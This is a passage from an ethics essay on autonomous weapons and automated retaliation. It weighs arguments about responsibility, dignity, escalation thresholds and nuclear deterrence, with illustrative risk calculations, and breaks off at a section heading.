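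These replies leave a smaller gap in responsibility, which Simpson and Müller accept. If engineers build a bridge to the right standard and a flood expected once in 300 years destroys it, nobody is to blame for the deaths. A carefully tested weapon used within its limits could also kill a civilian without anyone being at fault, although its owner might still owe compensation. Every kind of weapon causes some deaths like this, and Sparrow allows for accidents. He objects to weapons for which it is typically impossible to find anyone responsible for the deaths they cause, and no weapon now known to be in use clearly fits that description.

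### Control before launch

In the journal Ethics and Information Technology, the philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) gives the most developed recent defence of weapons that act alone, including those that nobody can supervise or recall after release. Many critics say such weapons cannot be under meaningful human control, which requires people to have enough understanding, time and power over a use of force to be answerable for it. Wood replies that controlling a weapon means being able to foresee and shape what it will do. Wood argues that a competent officer can do this before releasing the weapon, by choosing its range and warhead, the place and time of the attack, and the features that count as a target.

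Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, engine noise and ground vibration. It can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. An officer who knows this keeps it away from building sites, or releases it over farmland only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out. If it hits a bulldozer anyway, the officer took that risk knowingly, like a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing. Wood calls a rule requiring direct human control over each attack a "ban in disguise", and adds that it would also outlaw missile-defence systems that armed forces have used for decades.

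He is more worried about decision-support systems. A weapon that carries out an officer's plan is acting on the officer's decision, whereas people who defer to a machine's recommendations let it decide for them, even if they press the button themselves. A drone that nobody can recall may therefore be under better control than a target list that an officer approves without thinking.

Wood limits his defence. He assumes that the people using the weapon are trying to obey the law, does not claim that armies ought to use such weapons, and excludes weapons that keep learning in the field. Matthias was writing about exactly those learning machines, so the two disagree less than they seem to. The harder case for Wood is a neural network that engineers train and then freeze. It no longer changes, but nobody can read its rules, so an officer can know that it confuses bulldozers with tanks only if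 somebody has tested it near bulldozers.

Control set in advance also weakens with time, and it weakens faster where people move about. *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, Enemark's evidence to a British parliamentary committee, describes the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it. The Harpy has limits on time and area of the kind Wood recommends, but it is apparently not built to avoid harming people who walk up to the radar after launch. Wood can point out that a shell in flight will not avoid harming them either. But a shell lands within a minute or two, while a circling munition may search for much longer, and the officer's knowledge of who is on the ground becomes more outdated as it does. A search of an hour may be acceptable over open sea, even though ten minutes would be too long over a market.

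### Whether machines would do better than soldiers

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known case for delegation. Soldiers often break the laws of war, sometimes out of fear, fatigue or revenge. A machine feels none of these, and it can hold its fire even when doing so risks its own destruction. Arkin concludes that machines could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, and that using them is justified if fewer people die. He also proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block unlawful attacks. Heyns opposes fully autonomous weapons but grants much of this. He calls human compliance with the laws of war "appallingly low" and says that it is fair to compare machines with soldiers in the same situation, not with perfection.

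Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, doubts that software could apply the law at all. Soldiers may not attack civilians unless those civilians are taking a direct part in the fighting, and Red Cross guidance sets three conditions for that. The act must be likely to cause harm of a certain gravity, cause that harm directly, and be meant to help one side against the other. A woman carrying a crate across a road at night might meet all three conditions or none, depending on what is in the crate, where it is going and why. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban, suggests that some of the obstacles to making such judgments are permanent and that machines would never match people at them.

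David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, chaired a commission in 2014 that concluded nobody could program an autonomous weapon to follow the Geneva Conventions in ground operations. In *Drone warfare with a moral code*, published in Engelsberg Ideas in June 2026, he writes that he has changed his mind. In the system he describes, commanders would assign weights to military gain, civilian harm and confidence in the target's identity, and the system would record how it applied them. The commander who set the weights would answer for the result. Omand thinks this could make blame easier to trace than it is after a soldier's three-second decision under fire, but he does not cite a trial in which a weapon has worked this way.

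Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger, takes the other side in *We Shot the Wrong People*. He recalls a battle in Afghanistan in 2009 in which radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to an approaching enemy. He authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI that flagged contradictions in the reports might have helped, but he would not let it make the decision in close ground combat, where he says it computes probabilities and cannot judge intent. His story supports Arkin's view at least as much as his own, since well-trained people with good information still made the mistake. It does support human decisions in one respect, because Ramos could tell his commander at once that the decision had been his.

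Even if machines made fewer mistakes, Simpson and Müller think that counting lives, as Arkin does, would not be enough, because just war theory does not let benefits to some people make up for wrongs to others. They borrow an example from the philosopher James Lenman. Twenty million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so about 40 will die. One policy lowers everyone's risk to 1 in a million, and about 20 die. Another lowers the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million, and about 11 die. The second policy saves more lives, but it puts a million people in greater danger for the sake of the rest.

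Simpson and Müller argue that autonomous weapons can avoid this unfairness. An army that sends machines removes the risk to its own soldiers. If the machines are also more careful than soldiers, the risk to enemy civilians falls too, and nobody is worse off. They therefore require that enemy civilians face less risk than they would from an all-human force, and that the risk be as low as technology allows. If both conditions hold, they think a weapon that sometimes kills civilians could still be permissible, just as a dam that might burst can be worth building for the villagers below it.

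The conditions are reasonable, but average risk can fall while some people's risk rises. Suppose an all-human force would expose each of a district's 10,000 civilians to a 1 in 1,000 risk of death, so that about ten would die. Wood's anti-tank weapon lowers the risk to 1 in 3,300 for 9,900 of them but raises it to 1 in 50 for the 100 who drive tractors and bulldozers. Expected deaths fall from ten to five, but the drivers face twenty times the risk they did before. By Simpson and Müller's own reasoning, the army could not justify this to the drivers and would have to restrict the weapon further or leave it behind.

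Machines that kill fewer civilians per strike could still kill more in total if armies strike more often. Suppose crews kill four civilians in every hundred strikes and machines kill two. If machines are so cheap and safe for their owners that the army carries out three hundred strikes instead of one hundred, civilian deaths rise from four to six. Enemark argues more generally that fewer wrongs in each incident could come with more violence overall, especially if automated attack and defence happen faster than humans can understand. Simpson and Müller accept that making war too likely is a serious objection, and they do not claim to have answered it.

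Enemark also objects to judging machines against the human record, because if soldiers behaved worse, machines could behave worse too and still pass. Simpson and Müller's second condition avoids this problem because it requires the lowest risk that technology allows, which does not depend on how soldiers behave.

### Acting for the right reasons

In 2015 Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued that there is always something wrong with sending a machine to kill, however rarely it makes mistakes. They imagine a racist who longs to kill members of a certain ethnic group. An army drawn largely from that group invades his country, so he enlists, and he kills only people whom the laws of war allow him to kill. Something still seems wrong with sending him to fight. They infer that people who kill in war ought to do so for the right reasons, which a machine cannot do because it has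 no moral reasons for anything it does. They treat this as a strong objection that other considerations, such as saving many lives, could outweigh.

They also argue that moral reasoning cannot be written down as a set of rules, so no programmer could build it into a weapon. This claim has become less important because engineers no longer need to write the rules. Matthias observed in 2004 that neural networks can learn distinctions that their trainers cannot put into rules. He also observed that nobody can then read what the network has learned, so using one to avoid this objection makes the worry about responsibility worse.

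The example of the racist soldier is less clear than it seems. He may trouble us because he will follow the rules only as long as they let him kill the people he hates, and a drone has no such hatred. Defenders of the objection can reply that he would still trouble us even if we knew for certain that he would never break a rule, but people's intuitions about that differ.

Robillard and Wood would say that the reasons that count are those of the person who fired the weapon, which is why nobody thinks a torpedo needs reasons of its own. This reply works well when the order leaves little to judge. Someone who orders a weapon to "destroy the tanks in this square" has already done nearly all of the moral thinking, and the weapon only has to find tanks. But if the order is to "kill anyone who is taking part in the fighting", most of the thinking is still to be done, and the weapon has to sort the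 people in the street, a task that the laws of war expect of someone with judgement.

Reasons matter in sparing people as well as in killing them. The laws of war permit soldiers to kill an enemy soldier but do not oblige them to, and Enemark points out that soldiers have sometimes held back out of compassion. A commander can order a drone to spare whole categories of people, but the drone will not spare a particular person out of compassion.

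### Dignity

Asaro argues that lawful killing requires a person to consider the life at stake and judge that taking it is justified. He thinks an automated process does neither, so killing by one is arbitrary, however accurate it is. He wants a treaty to require an informed human decision in "each and every use of force". He is equally critical of human involvement that exists only for show, and says that a badly trained operator who confirms targets as they stream down a screen may be "no better than an automaton".

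Heyns reaches a similar conclusion from human rights law. He calls killing by autonomous weapons "death by algorithm" and would forbid weapons that lack meaningful human control even if they saved many lives. Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* (2015) explains that better engineering would not help, because people can lose their right to life, as soldiers do in war, and still have a claim to dignity. Özlem Ulgen's *Human Dignity in an Age of Autonomous Weapons* traces the idea to Immanuel Kant, who saw dignity as both a status all persons share and a duty to treat them with respect.

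Sparrow has moved in this direction himself. In *Robots and respect* (2016), he accepts that there is a case for autonomous targeting in some settings but objects that such weapons fail to show respect for the enemy. Jenkins and Purves, two of the three philosophers behind the right-reasons argument, reply in a paper also called *Robots and Respect* (2016) that autonomous weapons do not really differ on this point from weapons that armies already accept. A gunner shelling a trench 20 kilometres away gives no thought to any particular person in it, so if respect requires that thought, artillery also fails to show respect.

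The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey is critical of these weapons but has similar doubts. In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, Sharkey (2018) finds that "dignity" has several meanings, and that autonomous weapons violate dignity in more than one sense, but so do other weapons and technologies. She advises critics not to rely on dignity alone.

Simpson and Müller expect people to lose their horror of being killed by a robot, as they lost their reluctance to use self-checkout tills, and they think convention largely settles what counts as disrespect. This is their weakest reply because, although convention can settle whether a gesture is an insult, people have also grown used to practices that were degrading all along, such as slavery.

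The comparison with artillery is much stronger, and it defeats the claim that every death in war needs its own deliberation, but not a narrower claim about weapons that select individuals. A shell kills whoever is in the trench, whereas a hunting drone picks one person out of a crowd because that person fits a description. If the description depends on what people have done or intend to do, they have good reason to want someone capable of doubt to apply it. Asaro compares this to due process, the right to question a rule and how an official applies it. Soldiers in open battle get no such hearing, so the comparison with due process fits better where it is unclear whether the person is a fighter.

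### Three weapons compared

These arguments are much stronger against some weapons than others. The three weapons considered here are a warship's gun set to fire automatically at incoming missiles, a drone that spends half an hour hunting soldiers in a marked stretch of the front that civilians have left, and a drone sent into a town of 40,000 people to find and kill twelve named members of an armed group. In the table, a perfectly accurate machine is one that never mistakes an unlawful target for a lawful one.

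| Objection | Gun at sea | Drone in a marked area | Drone in a town | With a perfectly accurate machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It kills the wrong people | Applies, but rarely | Applies, mainly to the wounded and surrendering | Applies strongly | Disappears |
| Nobody can answer for a wrongful death | Weak | Weak if the software is fixed and well tested | Stronger, because results are harder to foresee | Disappears |
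| It cannot kill for the right reasons | Does not apply to missiles | Disputed | Strong | Remains |
| It violates dignity | Does not apply to missiles | Disputed | Strong | Remains |
| It makes attacks more frequent or wars faster | Slight | Applies | Applies | Remains |

Only the worries about error and blame apply strongly to the Phalanx gun, and better engineering could address both. In 1996, a Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* shot down an American aircraft towing a practice target. Both crew members survived. Investigators concluded that the ship's gunnery officer had given the order to fire too early, so they could identify who was responsible. People who disagree about almost everything else accept machines in this setting. Omand gives the example of a warship with seconds to respond to a swarm of drones, and Ramos allows that autonomous weapons may work on the open ocean.

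The drone in the marked area resembles the quadcopters that a Ukrainian manufacturer says killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar. Its targets are people, but the order leaves fairly little to judge as long as everyone there is a soldier who is still fighting. If one of them is badly wounded or raises his hands, the laws of war protect him, but a drone that recognises uniforms and not surrender will kill him. Engineers may overcome this technical limit. Until they do, a commander who knows about it and sends the drone anyway is to blame for the death. Once they do, only the dispute about dignity and reasons remains, and anyone who accepts artillery against the same soldiers will find it hard to object to the drone on those grounds alone.

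Every objection applies in the town. Suppose the drone wrongly matches one passer-by in 100,000 to its list. If it scans all 40,000 residents once, it will make 0.4 false matches on average. After ten scans with independent errors, the average rises to four, compared with twelve real targets, most of whom may be indoors. Even a correct match does not settle whether to attack, since a man on the list may have left the group or be lying wounded in a clinic.

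Perfect accuracy would remove the false matches and the doubts about each man's status, but it would not settle how many bystanders the drone may kill along with him. As Renic argues against prediction, data cannot settle a question of values. Omand would have an officer set the weights before launch, which at least makes an identifiable person responsible for them. But that officer chooses without knowing who will be near the target, and once the drone is operating on its own, nobody who sees the bystanders can change that choice.

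## Whether a machine may decide to retaliate or go to war

Objections about dignity and acting for the right reasons do not apply to a missile strike on an empty radar station across a border, and software might pick that target without error. Many people who accept automatic guns on warships would still object to software making a choice that could start a war.

One reason is that a war commits a whole political community. If a drone kills the wrong man, he and his family are wronged, but if a missile battery starts a war, a country's 40 million people may face bombing and conscription. Their state will also have to answer for the deaths on the other side, although almost none of the 40 million had any say in starting the war.

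The choice also depends on an opponent's intentions, which no sensor can detect. A weapon that targets tanks only has to recognise a tank, but a system that retaliates has to determine whether the other side meant to attack. Erskine and Miller recount a scenario by the American law professor Ashley Deeks in which autonomous underwater vehicles escalate to war, partly because the software cannot interpret a warning shot. A ship's captain knows that a shell landing 200 metres ahead of the bow is probably a warning, but software that registers only incoming fire would count it as an attack that missed. Programmers could add a rule for warning shots, but a rival who learned the rule could use it to fire first without triggering retaliation.

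Finally, some escalation is irreversible. A military can switch off a jammer that is blinding a radar, and a government can apologise for sinking a patrol boat and compensate the families. But a strike on a rival's capital or nuclear forces may make de-escalation impossible. The case against delegation is therefore weaker for acts that a person can undo within minutes.

### Who may commit a country to war

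The just war tests require a legitimate authority, and a country's constitution determines who holds it. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. The delegates who drafted it in 1787 changed "make war" to "declare war" so that a president could still repel sudden attacks. Germany's parliament must approve armed deployments abroad. British ministers can legally order military action without a vote, but in 2013 the government asked the House of Commons to support strikes on Syria and dropped the plan when MPs refused.

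A power to repel sudden attacks easily covers a ship's gun that shoots down an incoming missile. It is harder to justify under that power a system that goes on to destroy the base that launched the missile, and harder still to justify one that attacks the rival's command network. The US War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and in most cases to end their involvement within 60 days unless Congress authorises it. Two automated systems could fight a destructive exchange in less time than it takes to write that report.

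Defenders of automation can reply that governments have always delegated in advance. In the 1950s President Eisenhower authorised some commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from Washington. A legislature could pass a law listing the attacks that a system may answer and the weapons it may use. The decision would then belong to the legislature, just as Wood thinks a weapon's attack belongs to the officer who set its limits.

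This reply works for narrow defence but not for war. Wood's officer knows the field, the target and the time, but legislators voting years earlier cannot know whether a future attack will be a mistake, or whether a mediator will be close to a settlement when it happens. Judgements about last resort and proportionality depend on such facts, and Eisenhower's commanders could at least have doubted what they were seeing.

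Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. But a conventional strike could also start a war, even a nuclear one if it hit the wrong command network.

### Machines that fire and machines that advise

Toni Erskine of the Australian National University and Steven Miller of Harvard led a research project, which the Australian defence department funded from 2022 to 2025, on how AI could affect decisions to go to war. They treat automated self-defence and decision support as separate cases. Automated self-defence takes the decision away from the people entitled to make it, while decision support can leave them formally in charge but with very little to decide.

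In a 2024 article, *AI and the Decision to Go to War*, Erskine and Miller describe four "complications" they expect AI to bring. One is that AI displaces human judgement, on which deterrence depends. Another is automation bias, which can also erode skills, because officials who always accept a machine's assessments lose practice in making their own.

The remaining two complications concern institutions. Opaque software threatens legitimacy, because a state that goes to war has to justify itself to its citizens and other states. Britain held an inquiry into its reasons for invading Iraq in 2003. A similar inquiry would have far less to examine if the main reason for a war were a score that nobody could explain. AI may also disrupt chains of command. Erskine and Miller point out that the United States has 18 intelligence organisations, many of them rivals. If each used its own software, a president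 in a crisis might receive several conflicting machine-generated assessments.

Erskine argues that decision-support systems will weaken restraint. She says they make a war look more clearly permissible than it is and create a "risk of misplaced responsibility". Leaders who imagine that the software has weighed the decision may feel that it shares the blame, and so find it easier to start a war. She and the sociologist Jenny Davis extend the argument to whole governments. As software enters the process, officials lose track of who reviewed what, procedures allow less time for checking, and predictions from models trained on past conflicts tie future plans to old ones. They argue that a government that learns less from its mistakes in this way will also respond less to criticism from abroad.

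Each step is plausible, but this is a forecast, and no state has yet gone to war in a way that tests it. There is also some evidence that officers are less deferential. Paul Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges and found that their trust in AI depended on conditions such as non-lethal use, precision and human oversight. Their survey answers may be a poor guide to how they would act when missiles appeared to be on the way.

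Erskine's 2025 policy report collects 19 briefs from the project's researchers, and Erskine sent a shorter version to the UN Secretary-General. In one, Davis recommends prohibiting the automation of decisions to resort to force. She wants senior officers and intelligence specialists to make these decisions and to have enough technical training to question the software. She thinks technicians alone are not an adequate substitute. Deeks does not rule out delegating such decisions to machines, but she asks governments to say when domestic law allows it and to what standard. She also advises them to hesitate before using systems no more accurate than people, because adversaries may forgive a human error more readily than a machine's.

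Other briefs concern what the software should be used for and who is responsible for it. Benjamin Zala, who studies nuclear politics, would limit AI-assisted warning data to certain uses, such as planning evasive manoeuvres during an attack. He would also extend risk assessments to conventional weapons that threaten nuclear forces, and to non-nuclear allies that supply warnings. Erskine wants governments to state explicitly that political and military leaders remain responsible, and wants designers to avoid making software seem like a responsible agent. Mitja Sienknecht proposes an oversight body of technical, legal and ethical experts to take on "proxy responsibility" for what a machine does. Osonde Osoba supports rules for responsible use but warns that a slow review process could weaken deterrence by lengthening the time a state needs to respond.

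Davis and Deeks disagree less than they seem to if "resort to force" excludes shooting down a missile already in flight. A ban on machines deciding to resort to force would then cover retaliation but not interception. Many of the other recommendations call for education, research or risk assessment. These would help, but a commander could follow all of them and still not know which acts a machine must never take by itself.

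### The case for giving up control

The best argument for automating retaliation is that it might prevent an attack. Suppose a nuclear strike destroys half a country. Retaliating would kill millions and bring nobody back, so a sensible leader might hold fire. An attacker who expects this has less to fear. The American economist Thomas Schelling observed that a threat can become more believable when the person making it gives up the ability to back down. In a game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses, a driver can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window.

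Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" is a milder form of the same idea. Two climbers roped together near a cliff edge can't credibly threaten to jump, but one can move towards loose ground where both might slip. If a state would lose 10 units of whatever it values by giving way in a crisis, and 1,000 in a war, it does better to give way once the chance of war exceeds 1 per cent. A rival that would never start a war on purpose might well be willing to create a 2 per cent risk of one, for instance by handing some launch decisions to a machine.

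In 1960 Herman Kahn described the Doomsday Machine, an imaginary computer that would destroy all human life if it detected, say, five nuclear explosions on American soil. It took the commitment to retaliate to its extreme, and no deterrent could be more frightening or more certain. But a deterrent also has to be judged by what happens when it fails, and Kahn rejected the machine because a failure would kill too many people too automatically.

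The Soviet Union built a less extreme system, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how it worked. Once someone had activated it, Perimeter monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not communicate with the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. Perimeter therefore automated the transfer of authority but left the launch to a person. It may still exist in some form.

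Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on Perimeter, later argued that it also reduced the pressure to launch on an uncertain warning, because leaders knew that their forces would retaliate even if the leadership was killed. This is a point in favour of some automation. But the Soviet government kept the system secret, and a threat cannot deter an adversary who doesn't know about it, so Perimeter provides little evidence about whether automated threats deter. In 2019 two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, called for a US equivalent, arguing that faster and stealthier weapons leave a president too little time to respond.

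### Are automated threats more believable?

The American political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested Schelling's logic in three survey experiments, released in 2025 as *Out of the Loop* and published in January 2026. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against its forces there. In one version, President Putin kept control of the launch. In the other, Russia's AI would launch automatically if its early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or a deployment of strike aircraft. Both versions said that British and American intelligence had confirmed how the launch was controlled.

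The first experiment, in September 2023, randomly assigned 800 British citizens to one version or the other. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance of a Russian nuclear attack if NATO crossed the line about 12 percentage points higher than those who read about the ordinary threat. They also put the chance of an accidental launch about 13 points higher. Twenty per cent of them strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 per cent of the other group. Even so, between 42 and 47 per cent of participants in the two groups supported crossing it.

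A second experiment, run in February 2024 with about 1,060 people, omitted a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision. The automated threat was still more believable, but its effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

In October 2024, 117 members of the British Parliament read both versions in random order. They were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated, a difference of roughly ten or eleven members. But they did not find the automated threat more believable, and put the chance of a nuclear attack at about 39 per cent in both versions. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge, or may have thought a retreat would be easier to explain to voters. The experiment did not test either explanation.

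The results give Schelling's logic some support, though not quite as he would have predicted, since the public found automated threats more believable, while the MPs found them more persuasive but not more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest" in a later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*. The scenario also told participants that the system was real and switched on, which removed the hardest practical problem, proving this to an enemy. In a real crisis, a state would be reluctant to share its code as proof, because the enemy might find a weakness, and the state would also have a strong reason to bluff.

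The invader in this scenario gained from automation, and commitment does not inherently favour the side that is in the right. Commitment also works only if one side commits first and the other notices; in a game of chicken, two drivers who throw out their steering wheels at the same moment will crash.

### Building a device that would do wrong

Even if an automated threat works, it may be wrong to make one. The American philosopher Gregory Kavka examined the underlying problem in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978). In what he calls a Special Deterrent Situation, a nation can prevent a nuclear attack only by really intending to retaliate, because spies would discover a bluff. The intention would very likely prevent the attack. But if the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people for almost no benefit, and would clearly be wrong.

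Most moral philosophers have assumed that it is wrong to intend to do something one knows would be wrong. Someone who plans a murder, and fails only because the victim dies of a heart attack first, seems about as bad as a murderer. Kavka thinks deterrence is an exception. Most intentions matter because they lead to the act, but the intention to retaliate matters because it can deter an attacker, and if it does, the retaliation never happens. With millions of lives at stake, he thinks it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out.

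Kavka also argues that a rational and good leader cannot form the intention to retaliate, because nobody can rationally intend to do what they know they have conclusive reasons not to do. So it might be right for such a leader to become morally worse, for example through re-education that makes revenge seem more important than innocent lives. Kavka does not claim to have a satisfactory solution.

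Kavka notes that a defender can hand retaliation over to an agent that will certainly carry it out, and that strategists had considered both vengeful people and machines programmed to retaliate. A machine appears to let the leader remain good, since nobody will have to order the retaliation when the time comes.

But the leader still has to switch the machine on, intending it to fire if the attack comes. In a similar case on a smaller scale, the Iowa Supreme Court in 1971 upheld damages against a couple who had rigged a shotgun to a bedroom door in an empty farmhouse, where it badly wounded a man who had come to steal old bottles. The couple could not lawfully have shot him for that in person, so they could not lawfully set a trap to do it. A retaliation machine likewise moves the moral decision earlier without removing it. A machine with no override is in one respect worse than a leader's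 own intention to retaliate, because the leader can no longer relent after the attack.

McMahan (1985), in *Deterrence and Deontology*, sets out the strict view that such conditional intentions are wrong in themselves, because a person who has one is already committed to the act and only circumstances outside their full control prevent it. McMahan opposes nuclear deterrence but does not accept this argument against it. He thinks the people who would die if deterrence failed matter more than the leaders whose characters it might corrupt. David Gauthier rejected the paradox, arguing that if it is rational to form the intention, it is rational to carry it out, a view that MacIntosh (1991) examines in *Retaliation Rationalized*. David Lewis accepted the paradox outright, siding with Kavka in *Devil's Bargains*. Gauthier's position is hard to accept here, since it would have a leader kill millions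 for the sake of a policy that had just failed.

Kavka's argument applies only where a bluff would probably fail, and he expected such cases to be rare. Schwartz and Horowitz think a state may consider backing down if there is a reasonable chance that its rival has automated its launch. If so, a government could deter rivals by announcing a machine without connecting it, and would have no excuse for connecting it. If nobody believed the announcement, secretly connecting the machine would not deter anyone either. The argument therefore applies only where a state can prove that the machine is real, and few states would share enough of the code to do so.

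The argument also has to allow for mistakes. In 1978 Kavka required only that the threatened harm be smaller than or roughly equal to the harm prevented. In his 1987 book, *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, he changed this condition to count the probabilities as well. This change matters a great deal for a machine because it could fire when nobody has attacked.

### How often a machine could misfire

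Suppose a country faces a 2 per cent chance of nuclear attack each year, and an automated system would cut this to 1 per cent. If *f* is the yearly chance that the system fires by mistake, and the two risks are independent, the yearly chance of war with the system is 1 − (0.99 × (1 − *f*)), which equals 0.01 + 0.99*f*. The system therefore lowers the chance of war only if *f* is below about 1.01 per cent.

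| Arrangement | Yearly chance of war | Chance of war within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | 2% | 64% |
| Machine that never misfires | 1% | 39% |
| Machine with a 0.5% yearly chance of misfiring | 1.5% | 53% |
| Machine with a 1% yearly chance of misfiring | 2.0% | 63% |
| Machine with a 2% yearly chance of misfiring | 3.0% | 78% |

Experience alone could not show that a machine met this limit. A country would need about 300 years without a false launch to be 95 per cent confident that the yearly risk was below 1 per cent. Perimeter has existed for about 40 years. Even if it had been switched on throughout, with no false launch, its record would show with the same confidence only that the yearly risk was below about 7 per cent, and that would be the risk with a person making the final decision to launch.

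The risk of a mistaken launch depends largely on what triggers the machine. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. A machine that launched on warning alone might have started a war that night. Perimeter would not have reacted, because it required an actual explosion and a broken link to the leadership. Requiring several signals makes a mistaken launch less likely, but not by as much as multiplying their separate probabilities suggests, since one event can cause them all. If a country's own warhead exploded by accident near its command centre, the sensors would register a blast and the link could fail at the same moment.

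The example leaves out how bad each war would be. Suppose an attack kills 50 million people, retaliation kills 50 million more, and human leaders would retaliate after only half of all attacks. Without the machine, expected deaths are 2 per cent of 75 million, or 1.5 million a year. With it, every attack brings retaliation, so expected deaths from attacks are 1 per cent of 100 million, or 1 million a year. The machine therefore reduces expected deaths only if false launches add fewer than 500,000 a year. If each false launch led to a war that killed 100 million, the limit on *f* would fall to about 0.5 per cent.

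It also leaves out the rival, who may build a machine too. A fault in either machine could then start a war, and unless the second machine also prevented some attacks, each machine's risk of starting one by mistake would have to stay below about 0.5 per cent, even by the simpler count. The two risks may not be independent. False signals are most likely in a crisis, when forces are on alert and conventional strikes may be damaging communications, which is also when a government would be most tempted to switch the machine on. A government that felt safe behind its machine might take more risks in smaller conflicts, as the invader of Estonia does in the British experiments.

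The figure for prevented attacks is also an assumption. Nobody knows whether automation would cut the yearly risk of attack by half, by a tenth or not at all, and an experiment that shifted opinions by nine or twelve points cannot settle the question. If automation cut the risk only from 2 per cent to 1.8 per cent, the limit on false launches would be about 0.2 per cent.

Finally, the example treats a war started by the rival and a war started by the machine as equally bad. Many people think killing is worse than failing to prevent a killing, and they would set the limit lower. Kavka tried to accommodate people who think some acts are always wrong by allowing at most a small risk of committing such an act. But at a risk of 0.5 per cent a year, the chance of at least one false launch over 50 years is about 22 per cent.

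## Setting the thresholds a system may not cross alone

An escalation threshold is a limit, set in advance, that a system may not cross without a specified human decision. Both software and a tired officer must be able to tell when a drone has reached it, so "avoid provoking the other side" does not qualify. A usable threshold would be: "The drone may not fire on any vessel with people aboard unless the fleet commander approves that shot. Until then it stays at least two kilometres away and keeps filming." This rule specifies an act, a condition someone can check, the person who decides, and what the drone does in the meantime. The last part is easy to forget, but a drone with no orders for the wait may keep closing on the vessel.

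### What a threshold can limit

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) sorts the ways of controlling an autonomous weapon into three groups. Armed forces can restrict the weapon, control its surroundings (for example by keeping civilians out), or have a person supervise it and step in. In a busy strait, no navy can clear out the merchant ships and a supervisor may have only seconds to act, so restrictions on the weapon matter most.

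| Limit on | Example | Can software check it? | Can the rival see it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Missiles and drones only | Only as well as it classifies objects | Partly, from past behaviour | Misses what the target means to the rival |
| Place | Nothing beyond the median line | Yes, unless jamming disrupts navigation | Yes, if the line is on charts | The rival may dispute the line |
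| Duration | Thirty minutes per activation | Yes | No | Much can change in thirty minutes |
| Number of attacks | Two per patrol | Yes | Only afterwards | One attack may be enough to start a war |
| Weapon effect | May jam but not sink | Yes | Partly | Jamming can look like the start of an attack |
| Peace, crisis or war | No attacks on ships in peacetime | No, a person must set it | Only if a government announces it | The two sides may disagree about which it is |

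Limits on time and place work mainly by reducing the number of objects a system can misidentify. Suppose 40 harmless vessels an hour come into a drone's view and it wrongly flags 1 per cent of them. A four-hour patrol produces 1.6 false alarms on average, and a half-hour patrol produces 0.2. Halving the patrol radius cuts the area to a quarter, and the number of ships inside it at any moment falls by roughly the same proportion.

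A cap on attacks has to cover the whole fleet. If each drone may attack twice and a navy sends out 20, the fleet may attack 40 times. Limits on a weapon's effects are most dependable when they are physical. A drone that carries no anti-ship missile cannot sink a ship, even if its software is faulty or has been hacked.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants governments to put several of these limits into a treaty. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict and on those that target people. Other autonomous weapons could attack only "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, radars and warships, and only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. Further limits would cover how long a weapon operates, over what area and how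 many times it attacks, though the paper gives no figures. As far as feasible, a person should be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off, and otherwise the weapon must destroy or disable itself. According to the ICRC, armed forces already keep most such weapons away from civilians and supervise almost all of them in real time.

These limits would do more to protect civilians than to prevent escalation. A warship is a military objective by nature, yet attacking one in peacetime is one of the most likely ways to start a war. But part of the ICRC's reasoning is also useful for preventing escalation. Because the user of an autonomous weapon cannot know exactly what it will hit, the ICRC holds that commanders must check beforehand that every strike it could make would be lawful, throughout the area and period in which it is active. A commander worried about escalation can apply the same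 test to the most sensitive object that might come within range. If a nuclear-armed submarine might surface in the patrol area, the limits have to be as strict as an encounter with it would require.

Earlier treaties, which the ICRC cites as models, set precise limits. The 1907 Hague convention on naval mines requires drifting mines to become harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them. Under a 1996 protocol, no more than one in ten anti-personnel mines scattered from a distance may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts munitions with fewer than ten explosive submunitions if, among other conditions, each submunition can find a single target and disable itself.

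### Why conspicuous lines hold

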